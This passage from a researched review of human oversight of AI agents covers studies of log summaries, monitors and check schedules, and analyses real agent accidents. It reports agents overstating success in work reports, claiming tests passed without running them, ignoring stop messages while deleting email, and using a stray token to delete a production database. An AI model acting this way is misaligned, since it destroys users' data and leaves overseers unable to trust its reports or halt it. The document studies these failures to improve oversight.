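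In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three wanted to handle this in different ways. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

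A clearer log could have helped the people who overlooked the estimated price, but those who noticed it needed a way to get the actual price. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted the result anyway. It was also sometimes unclear what counted as an error. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that "probably good enough".

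### Three ways to summarize a run

In the second study, twelve participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. Eight of them had taken part in the first study. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand, linked them to highlighted screenshots, and kept the full log available.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary briefly explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The specification summary listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests.

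| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification summary had the best results but took the longest. Its lead over the flowchart was small, with 15 of 23 wrong answers caught against 9 of 23. Each summary also had its own tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. The study was exploratory and is better evidence about how people reason than about which summary is best.

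On average, participants liked the specification most and the original log least. But when some of them ranked the designs by how well each one helped with checking an answer, the original log came first because it had the most detail.

### A faster interface that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log. Selecting a requirement scrolled the log to the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant the answer was unknown. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original log. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

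Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that results in seconds and results on a rating scale can be compared. For two separate groups of observations,

*g* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s* × (1 − 3 / (4*N* − 9))

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages with the new and original interfaces, *s* is their pooled standard deviation, and *N* is the total number of observations. The last factor corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the gap. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

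When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the original. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by the pooled standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds gives −0.67. The small-sample correction for 26 observations is 0.97, which brings Hedges' *g* to −0.65.

| | Original log | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
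|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgments, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

For accuracy, the researchers used a version of the measure designed for comparing the same people under two conditions.

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the original log and 37 with the new interface. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each, so although the new interface helped people find errors sooner, it didn't help them find more. The two extra correct judgments came from the correct answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the original log and none with the new interface.

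All three intervals are wide. The one for time includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. The confidence result also compares errors people missed with one interface to errors they missed with the other, and these may have been different errors. The result still deserves attention because confident people have little reason to keep looking. Most of the programmers who missed silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were also confident.

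Free access to the web may have hidden some benefit of the new interface. Many participants checked the answer by doing the task themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Why a sensible process hides a wrong answer

Six participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer because the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. But an agent can choose the right website, open the right page and then copy the wrong price. A flowchart would have a box for "check ticket prices" whether or not the agent read the prices correctly.

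The full log contains the wrong price, but also every click, scroll and failed search, and participants found the volume overwhelming. Shortening the log removes the details of how the agent carried out each step, and many of the errors are in those details.

The specification summary partly avoids this problem because it starts from what must be true of a correct answer. Its list of assumptions helped some participants find errors. However, the researchers relied on the agent's log to decide whether each requirement was met, so participants saw a check mark even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. The researchers suspect that these marks contributed to the false confidence. In the pizza task, a check mark beside "three items in the cart" would have repeated the agent's mistake. A safer design would take the number of items from the cart itself.

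Every participant in the third study also said that the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One pointed out that they could check individual facts but couldn't tell whether the search was complete.

### Whether agents' reports match their actions

Many operators read only the message an agent writes when it finishes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of practitioners doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of those sessions. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

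They also examined 339 claims that agents had admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated the work's success. Errors that nobody challenged may follow a different pattern.

Many of these claims accompanied real work. In one case, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request hadn't changed. An operator who checked only the test results would have found nothing wrong. In another case, an agent reported that the live version of a service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but it was still running the old code.

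After a challenge, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out the problem. Agents spent a median of 5.6 minutes responding and running tools.

Agents' reports may be more reliable when they admit failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents built or improved other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they give operators with limited time some reason to check claims of success first.

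An accurate report can also leave out what the operator needs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, matched reports to actions in 5,115 coding sessions and found that a report referred to 9.4% of the actions on average. A low percentage isn't a fault in itself, since the median session had 59 actions and operators don't want a report that lists them all.

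The finding about plans is more troubling. When an agent followed its stated plan, its report tended to match its actions, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. An operator who compared the report with the plan would therefore find a reassuring match in sessions where the agent had done something else. The measure is coarse because it compares sequences of broad action types, such as reading and writing, and because the median report contained only four claims.

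*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reader could learn from different records of the same work. AI models generated 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks, answered them and graded the answers. The answering model scored 52.0% when given the agent's reports, 73.6% when given everything displayed in the terminal, and 92.7% when given the complete record, including the agent's reasoning.

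In one task, the agent found that its change could cause a server error for some users after they changed their password, but it didn't explain in its progress reports when this would happen. More often, the agent mentioned the relevant event in its report but gave too little detail to answer the question. Annotators placed 55% to 59% of the lost information in this category. Adding the evidence to the report made a detectable difference, but adding another brief mention did not.

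The reports' length was only part of the problem. When a model with access to the full record rewrote them at about the same length, scores rose from 67% to 75% on the subset of cases tested. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly. An operator who knows what to ask can therefore often get the answer from the agent, but the report may contain nothing that would prompt the question.

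People would probably gain less than the model did from the terminal text, because it was about four times as long as the reports and people, unlike a model, can get bored and start skimming.

### Checking the claims automatically

Software can compare a report with the log before the operator reads either. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses an AI model to check each claim in a report against the log. Its instructions drew on errors the researchers had already cataloged, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of the code. The detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

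Some automatic checkers accept too many claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had an older, smaller model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the human coder only 36%. In one session, the agent had reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running them. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts, but an operator who saw a check mark based on them would have had no warning that they were unreliable.

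### Picking out the steps that matter

Other tools direct the operator to the parts of the log worth reading. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labeled 1,177 steps from 96 logs of browser agents. About 25% of the steps contained evidence needed to check the agent's answer. The rest were mostly page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and dead ends.

Their tool uses an AI model to select the relevant pages, then reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. For example, someone who asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit can see that the agent searched in Highland Park, correct the location on the page and get the right result.

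Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and submitted the answer they believed was correct for each. They used the tool for four and an ordinary chat interface with links and a log for the other four. They were right 46 times out of 56 with the tool and 42 out of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their correct answers took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. As with Magentic-UI, there is stronger evidence that the tool makes checking faster than that it makes checking more accurate.

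The tool also missed about one in seven relevant pages. By design, it leaves out plans the agent abandoned. This saves time, but it could hide that an agent gave up on an official website and used a worse source.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that keeps abandoned options visible for researchers whose agents work for hours. It draws the run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, along with the agent's reasons. In the paper's example, a researcher returns in the morning to 46 experiments. Overnight, the agent has narrowed six families of AI models to two and chosen a scoring rule that discards partly correct answers. Either choice could change the conclusion, and both would be hard to find in a transcript.

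Fourteen researchers who tried the interface rated the agent's decisions as clearer and their own workload as lower than with a standard workspace. The Magentic-UI participants also felt surer of their judgments with the new interface, but they caught no more errors.

### Choices the user was never shown

An agent may make a reasonable choice that the user would have wanted to make themselves. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan et al., 2026) tested whether AI monitors can find such choices. One part of the test used 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to one of the agent's decisions. For each session, the monitor received only the record from before the objection and had to identify the decision that most needed the user's confirmation.

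Eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 on how closely their answer matched the decision the user had objected to. When the researchers then organized the record into units that linked each request to the agent's actions and response, seven of the eight models scored higher, but the highest score was still only 0.52.

Every one of those sessions contained a decision worth raising with the user. In a separate test, only half of the sessions did, and the monitors had to decide whether to alert the user. With the organized record, GLM-5.3 alerted the user in 54% of the sessions that contained such a decision and 16% of those that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna alerted the user in most sessions of both kinds, 94% and 84% respectively.

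If 10 sessions in 100 contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would catch about five and raise about 14 false alarms. Luna would catch about nine and raise about 76. Operators who received that many false alarms would probably learn to dismiss them, as the Therac-25 operators did.

Sun and colleagues also added a review step based on this method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks with known pitfalls. In one, the agent could improve a classifier by adding 80 training examples, but eight of them were altered copies of examples reserved for testing it. Without the review, the agent reported that accuracy had risen from 71.7% to 75.0% and didn't mention the copies. With the review, it found the copies, told the user and kept the original version. The researchers ran each task once with the review and once without, so the cases illustrate what the review can do but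 not how often it would succeed.

They also examined why three of the monitors failed on the real sessions. In every failure, the monitor's input included the relevant events, but the monitor either failed to identify which decision mattered to the user or described it incompletely. A device maker would call this a failure of cognition, and giving the monitor more of the log would not fix it.

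## Watching a browser agent as it works

Someone who watches an agent work has a chance to stop it before it mistakenly places an order or gives out a phone number. An operator who reads the log finds such errors only after the run. Browser agents suit live supervision because most of what they do is visible as clicks and typing on ordinary web pages.

### Text on one side, the page on the other

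Many browser agents have a split screen that lists the agent's plan and actions on one side and shows the web page as the agent uses it on the other. The operator needs both because they don't always match. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which eight people supervised three agents. The most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action listed and the action carried out. In one travel booking, the list showed "click July 4th" while the page had July 9 selected.

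The agent also stops to ask for confirmation before some sensitive steps. How often it stops depends on the product and its settings. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, which resemble the manual, auto and "bypass permissions" modes in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the side panel starts in the automatic mode.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" for certain sites that, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*, paused the agent when the user became inactive. Such a pause can establish that somebody is at the screen, but not that they have noticed anything. The software vendor Spur reports that OpenAI has since retired the agent, and that the July 2026 replacement asks before making bookings and payments.

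### Sixteen websites with a trap in each

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues tested what people notice. Dark patterns are web designs, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data, that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. The researchers built 16 websites modeled on popular shopping, social media and video sites, and put one dark pattern in each.

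Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on another eight. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation. Participants watched a recording of the agent, OpenAI's Operator, in a split screen. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

For half of the tasks, the table gives the share of people who avoided the trap. The last column shows what the agent did without a supervisor in an earlier test on the same sites.

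| Trap | Alone | Supervising | Agent without a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Choice that leads to an unexpected result | 70% | 92% | Avoided it |
| Misleading claims about what others chose | 100% | 91% | Avoided it |
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% | Stopped to ask |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% | Stopped to ask |
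| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% | Stopped to ask |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% | Stopped to ask |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% | Stopped to ask |
| Average of all 16 tasks | 72% | 85% | |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks. In their published rates, avoidance improved in ten tasks, stayed at 100% in four, and declined in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's result can change a rate by about nine percentage points. The decline on misleading claims about other shoppers is a difference of one person.

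The agent's own behavior probably accounts for much of the higher average. Without a supervisor, it had avoided 11 of the 16 traps. If the recordings show the same behavior, participants could succeed on those 11 tasks by letting the video play. They averaged 98% on them, compared with 90% alone. On the five tasks where the agent had stopped to ask, people averaged 54% when supervising and 33% alone. That is a real improvement if it holds up in a larger study, but supervisors still fell for the trap nearly half the time on these tasks, where their own answers mattered most.

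Some of the improvement also came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided traps they had not identified. Because every site contained a trap, stopping always looked like good supervision. The study had no harmless sites on which to count wrongful denials, so its results don't distinguish better judgment from greater willingness to refuse.

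Other agents may give their supervisors less help. *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents* reports that in a test with 700 tasks, dark patterns steered leading agents to the harmful outcome more than 70% of the time, compared with 31% for people. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. The human figure is close to the 28% failure rate of Tang and colleagues' participants working alone, but the agents did far worse than Operator had.

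*SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that people and agents were both especially susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information. Tang and colleagues' participants had trouble with the same three when they worked alone. This overlap makes human supervision less useful, because people may miss the same traps that catch agents.

### Avoiding a trap without noticing it

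After each task, Tang and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything manipulative. When people worked alone, 59% of the answers were "no", compared with 66% when they supervised an agent. If those figures cover all 176 tasks in each condition, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. Even so, avoidance rose without any sign that people noticed more manipulation.

The interviews give better evidence that supervisors saw less. Four participants said they focused only on the product the agent selected, so they missed manipulative claims attached to other products. Two others inspected only the tab the agent opened. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then revisited the site, realized the bags might be too small, and said they would not have chosen them.

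Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling. In the device makers' terms it is a failure of perception, because the participants never took in the information they needed to object. The layout contributes because the page shows wherever the agent has gone, so the agent's choice determines what the operator sees. Operators also have to look away from the page to read the text, and eight participants said they switched back and forth and often missed actions because the display changed so fast. The recording may have made the tunneling worse, since nobody could scroll up or open another tab.

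Cognition failed too, because the text listed what the agent was doing but not why. Thirteen participants said they had to guess the reasons, and one asked whether the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Tang and colleagues argue that interpreting the agent left people with less attention for the website. Their evidence that workload rose comes from participants' comments about the split screen, so it doesn't show by how much.

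If the agent explained its choice, users would have less to guess, but they still wouldn't see the products it had passed over. To show those, the screen has to display more of the page. One participant wanted to pick from the agent's top three choices. Tang and colleagues suggest marking on the page which parts the agent has read, which options it considered, and any suspicious features, such as boxes ticked in advance. This would also reduce switching between panels. They haven't tested these designs, and the marks could draw users' attention away from whatever the agent failed to mark.

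It matters whether the operator notices a trap even when the agent avoids it. In the unsupervised test, agents often avoided manipulation by accident, such as by taking the first product with a reasonable price, and some that noticed a preselected box left it ticked. An operator who never saw the trap cannot tell whether the agent was careful or lucky, and will be no better prepared when an agent falls for one. Researchers who record only whether the trap was avoided would attribute the agent's success to the screen.

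### The cost of checking and the cost of redoing

Watching an agent constantly is tiring and defeats the purpose of delegating the work. The agent can instead call the operator back at chosen moments. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, six of the eight participants said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take control at any time. Seven disliked checking only at the end, because an early mistake could have spoiled everything after it.

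When people found a wrong result, they usually went back to the start, looked through the steps until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues built a model of this routine to find the schedule of checks that takes the least time. Suppose the operator has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. In slightly simplified notation, the expected remaining time is

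*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* · *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*ₘ [*D*ₘ + *F* + *R*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1)]

with the sum running over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*.

- *C* is the time the check takes.
- *P* is the probability that every step since the last check is correct.
- *Q*ₘ is the probability that the first error is at step *m*.
- *D*ₘ is the time to look through the steps up to *m*, *F* the time to explain the fix, and *R*ₘ the time to redo steps *m* to *j*.
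- *V* is the expected time from a given step onward if the operator follows the best schedule from there.

The model omits the time for the agent's first attempt, which is the same under every schedule. *F* doesn't affect the comparison either, because each error needs fixing no matter when the operator finds it.

Take a task with two steps, such as choosing a flight and then a hotel near the arrival airport. Each step has a 90% chance of being right. A check takes 5 seconds, looking at one past step takes 5, and redoing a step takes 20. If only one step remains, the expected time *V* satisfies

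*V* = 5 + 0.1 × (5 + 20 + *V*), so *V* = 8.3 seconds.

Checking after each step costs twice that, or 16.7 seconds. With a single check at the end, an error in the first step means redoing both steps, while an error in the second means looking through two steps and redoing one. The expected time *E* is therefore

*E* = 5 + 0.1 × (5 + 40 + *E*) + 0.09 × (10 + 20 + 8.3), so *E* = 14.4 seconds.

The single check is faster here, but a less accurate agent or a slower check can change the answer.

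| Chance that a step is right | Time per check | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 s | 16.7 s | 14.4 s |
| 80% | 5 s | 25.0 s | 26.0 s |
| 80% | 10 s | 37.5 s | 33.5 s |

In longer tasks an early error can spoil many more steps, so intermediate checks become more valuable.

### Forty-eight people and two schedules

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks at the times the model recommended and once with a check only at the end. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps.

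The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They saved about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but late errors took 4.5% longer to deal with because the earlier checks had found nothing. Each check took 38% less time on average because people only had to consider the most recent steps. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks.

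These results probably overstate the saving in ordinary use. Six of each person's seven runs contained an error, and the 13.5% saving appears to come from those six. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. More accurate agents would need fewer checks. The experiment also compared the model's schedule only with a check at the end, so it doesn't show whether the schedule is better than a simpler rule, such as one check halfway through.

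A bigger problem for safety is the model's assumption that a check always reveals any existing error. Even in the researchers' first study, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 runs. The model also treats everything before a confirmed step as correct, so an operator who approved a bad step by mistake would later start looking for the error in the wrong place.

The model includes only time and assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong, but an agent can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. Suppose a step has a 1% chance of making a booking that would take an hour to put right. The expected loss is 36 seconds, so a five-second check that reliably catches the error is worthwhile, but only if it happens before the booking. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. *From Language Models to World-Acting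 Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, describes asking only after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

### Plans, predictions and alarms

An operator can also intervene before the run starts, by correcting the plan. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of dividing the work between person and agent, with 48 participants on live websites. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the ones they saw. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people didn't become correspondingly better at intervening.

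This fits the device makers' preference for removing a hazard over warning about it. It also means that a low number of harmful outcomes is weak evidence that operators can catch problems, since they may have encountered fewer problems. According to the interviews, whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to call for their judgment. No strategy was best on every subjective measure.

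Software could instead learn when to involve the operator. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes AI models trained on 400 browsing sessions to predict when a user would step in. The trained models predicted this 61% to 63% better than the same models without the training, and user satisfaction rose by 37% when an agent used the predictions. But a model trained on when people do step in won't necessarily learn when they should. Tang and colleagues' participants reported noticing nothing manipulative about two-thirds of the time when they were supervising, so a model trained on their behavior could learn not to involve the operator in many of the cases where it should.

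An alarm that doesn't depend on the operator's habits avoids this. *CURA* (2026) proposes one that uses screenshots and records of the agent's actions to compare a run with the normal course of successful runs, without changing the agent. Such an alarm should be good at catching an agent that is lost or repeating the same steps. It may be much worse at catching an agent that leaves a pre-ticked box alone, because the agent still finishes the task smoothly and the run looks like a success.

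## Accidents with deployed agents and the label "user error"

Participants in oversight experiments usually have little to lose, but when a deployed agent destroys something valuable, the people involved soon argue about whose fault it was. A root-cause analysis, like the device makers' fault trees, works back from the harm to something that somebody could change. For a supervised agent, an analyst needs to know what the operator could see, when a person could last have prevented the harm, and whether anyone made a use error. The operator clearly allowed the commands that led to the loss in only one of the four accidents below.

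### Stop messages that did not stop the agent

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had used an agent called OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about what followed and included a description of a screenshot of the conversation.

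The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room. The condensed version left out Yue's instruction, and the agent began deleting email. Its commands appeared in the chat with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and ended the process.

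*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The loss may have been smaller, because a comment in the screenshot refers to trashing the messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

Yue noticed the problem, understood it and objected within about a minute of her first question, but her objections didn't stop the agent. Release notes that OpenClaw (2026) published soon afterwards list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new phrases that stop it. The notes don't mention Yue, but the match with her messages is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it implies that the earlier version had treated both as ordinary conversation. Unlike a stop button, this method still depends on wording, because a stop phrase has to be the whole message and the notes don't list "Stop don't do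 anything".

An earlier cause was that the agent had permission to delete email, and only a sentence in the conversation told it to wait. Zhong and colleagues found that instructions had dropped out of a long session in this way in 28 of their 290 reports. They point out that a better model alone can't fix this, because the model no longer has the instruction. Once the deletions began, Yue could only limit the damage. Her last reliable chance to prevent it was before the run, when she could have given the agent permission to read email but not to delete it.

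Under the wider definition, relying on the typed instruction was a use error because it led to a result that Yue didn't expect. The stop messages were also use errors if different words would have worked. The remedy in both cases is to change the software. An analysis limited to approval prompts would also leave out the critical task of stopping a running agent.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

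PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the sequence. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found the API token it needed, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file. It then sent a single command to Railway, which hosted the database, and Railway's system carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

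The next morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data, Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog.

Crane doesn't describe anyone at PocketOS having a decision to make during those nine seconds, and he doesn't say whether Cursor was allowed to run commands without approval. If it was, someone had given up the chance to refuse this command, though having that chance might not have prevented the deletion. The command contained "volumeDelete" and an alphanumeric identifier, but nothing in it showed that the volume held production data. An operator who thought the volume belonged only to staging, as the agent apparently did, could have read the command carefully and still approved it.

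The clearest use error happened earlier, on a different screen, when someone at PocketOS created the token to add and remove web domains without knowing that it could also delete databases. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning and that every token has full powers. Abdelwahab disputes the second claim, because Railway offers narrower tokens, but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. In both accounts, the interface helped cause a failure of cognition.

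A narrower token might not have helped. Apart from a kind meant for third-party apps, the tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in which projects or environments they can access, and he doesn't describe any limit on what they can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains would presumably have needed access to production, where the database was.

Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay for programs too. The delay is what device makers call safe design, and it would let someone undo the deletion even if the next operator had approved it.

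Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, and it replied that it had "violated every principle I was given" and had guessed instead of checking. Crane presents this as a confession. The list of broken rules is easy to verify, but the model gave its reasons afterwards, when asked, so they are weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

### Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a service run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported, in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, that engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of AWS's 39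 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default, and that the engineer's permissions had been "broader than expected". Wang and colleagues, who worked from published reports, add that Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the two-person sign-off normally required for production changes.

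None of these accounts describes the approval step. If Kiro requested approval before deleting the environment, the engineer approved a harmful action, and an investigator would want to know what the request displayed. If it didn't, somebody had changed the default or approved a whole class of actions in advance. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the second explanation. The last chance for a person to prevent the outage was either at an approval prompt or in the earlier decision to let Kiro work alone with that role. The public evidence doesn't show which, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether this was an unsafe approval.

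Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The permissions would indeed have let a person delete the environment, but someone or something still had to choose to delete it. The FDA would call this a mixed hazard. The label "user error, not AI" treats the two causes as alternatives, when the outage may have needed both.

Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access, which changes the system the engineer works in. The review will help most if the reviewer sees what the action would do, not just the request the engineer saw.

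A similar dispute followed outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference had disappeared before a meeting about them. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A later Fortune article (2026) quotes Amazon as saying, apparently about the same incident, that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a "user error" do more damage than it should have. An engineer who follows bad advice has made a use error, perhaps through automation bias, but the advice is still part of the cause.

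### An owner who let the agent run the commands

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' records. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he explains that he was moving another of his websites to AWS and had planned to do it gradually. He wanted the two sites to share infrastructure, although Claude advised against it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*.

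Grigorev used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. The command `terraform plan` lists the changes it would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` removes everything that Terraform is managing in that project. Instead of going through the plan himself, Grigorev "let Claude Code run terraform plan and then terraform apply", as he wrote. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, describes a series of small decisions that each sounded reasonable and ended with the agent running `terraform destroy` on the production system. The command deleted the database and the snapshots meant for recovering it, but Grigorev eventually got the data back.

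In this case a person did have a decision to make. Terraform lists its changes before making them so that somebody can review them, and Grigorev left both the review and the execution to the agent. His sentence shows that he allowed the commands it names, but not that he read and approved a separate prompt for `terraform destroy`, so the case is better evidence of delegated review than of a careless click.

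This was a use error, and in Norman's terms a mistake rather than a slip, because Grigorev did what he meant to do. The last chance to prevent the loss came just before the destroy command ran. Terraform normally lists what it is about to remove and waits for someone to type "yes", but an agent can type "yes" itself or disable the prompt.

More training would probably not have helped, since Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it. A lock against deleting the database, or backups that Terraform couldn't remove, would have given better protection.

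### The label in each party's account

The people and organizations involved in these accidents, or writing about them, explained them very differently. Yue called hers a "Rookie mistake" in a reply quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, classes the same event as a malfunction. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

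| Accident | Explanation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Yue: a rookie mistake | The agent carried on after three messages telling it to stop |
| OpenClaw | OECD entry: the agent ignored a safety rule | Compaction had removed the rule, and nothing else enforced it |
| PocketOS | Crane: failures by Cursor and Railway | PocketOS kept a powerful token where the agent could read it |
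| PocketOS | Abdelwahab: a misguided agent, a token with too much access and an old route for commands | Whether anyone at PocketOS could have stopped the command |
| Kiro | Amazon: user error, not AI | Who or what chose to delete the environment |
| DataTalks.Club | Tom's Hardware: improper supervision | Why one command could remove the snapshots as well as the database |

Some of these parties had an interest in who was blamed. Amazon sells Kiro, and Crane had contacted lawyers. Yue had no obvious reason to protect OpenClaw, but an operator who accepts the blame can still be wrong about the cause. If OpenClaw's developers had accepted her explanation, they would have had no reason to look at their stop phrases.

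"User error" fits the DataTalks.Club loss best, but even there it explains little about why the damage was so great. It fits the PocketOS deletion worst, because no operator appears to have had a decision to make when it happened. The label might be accurate in the Kiro case, but Amazon hasn't published the facts needed to confirm it.

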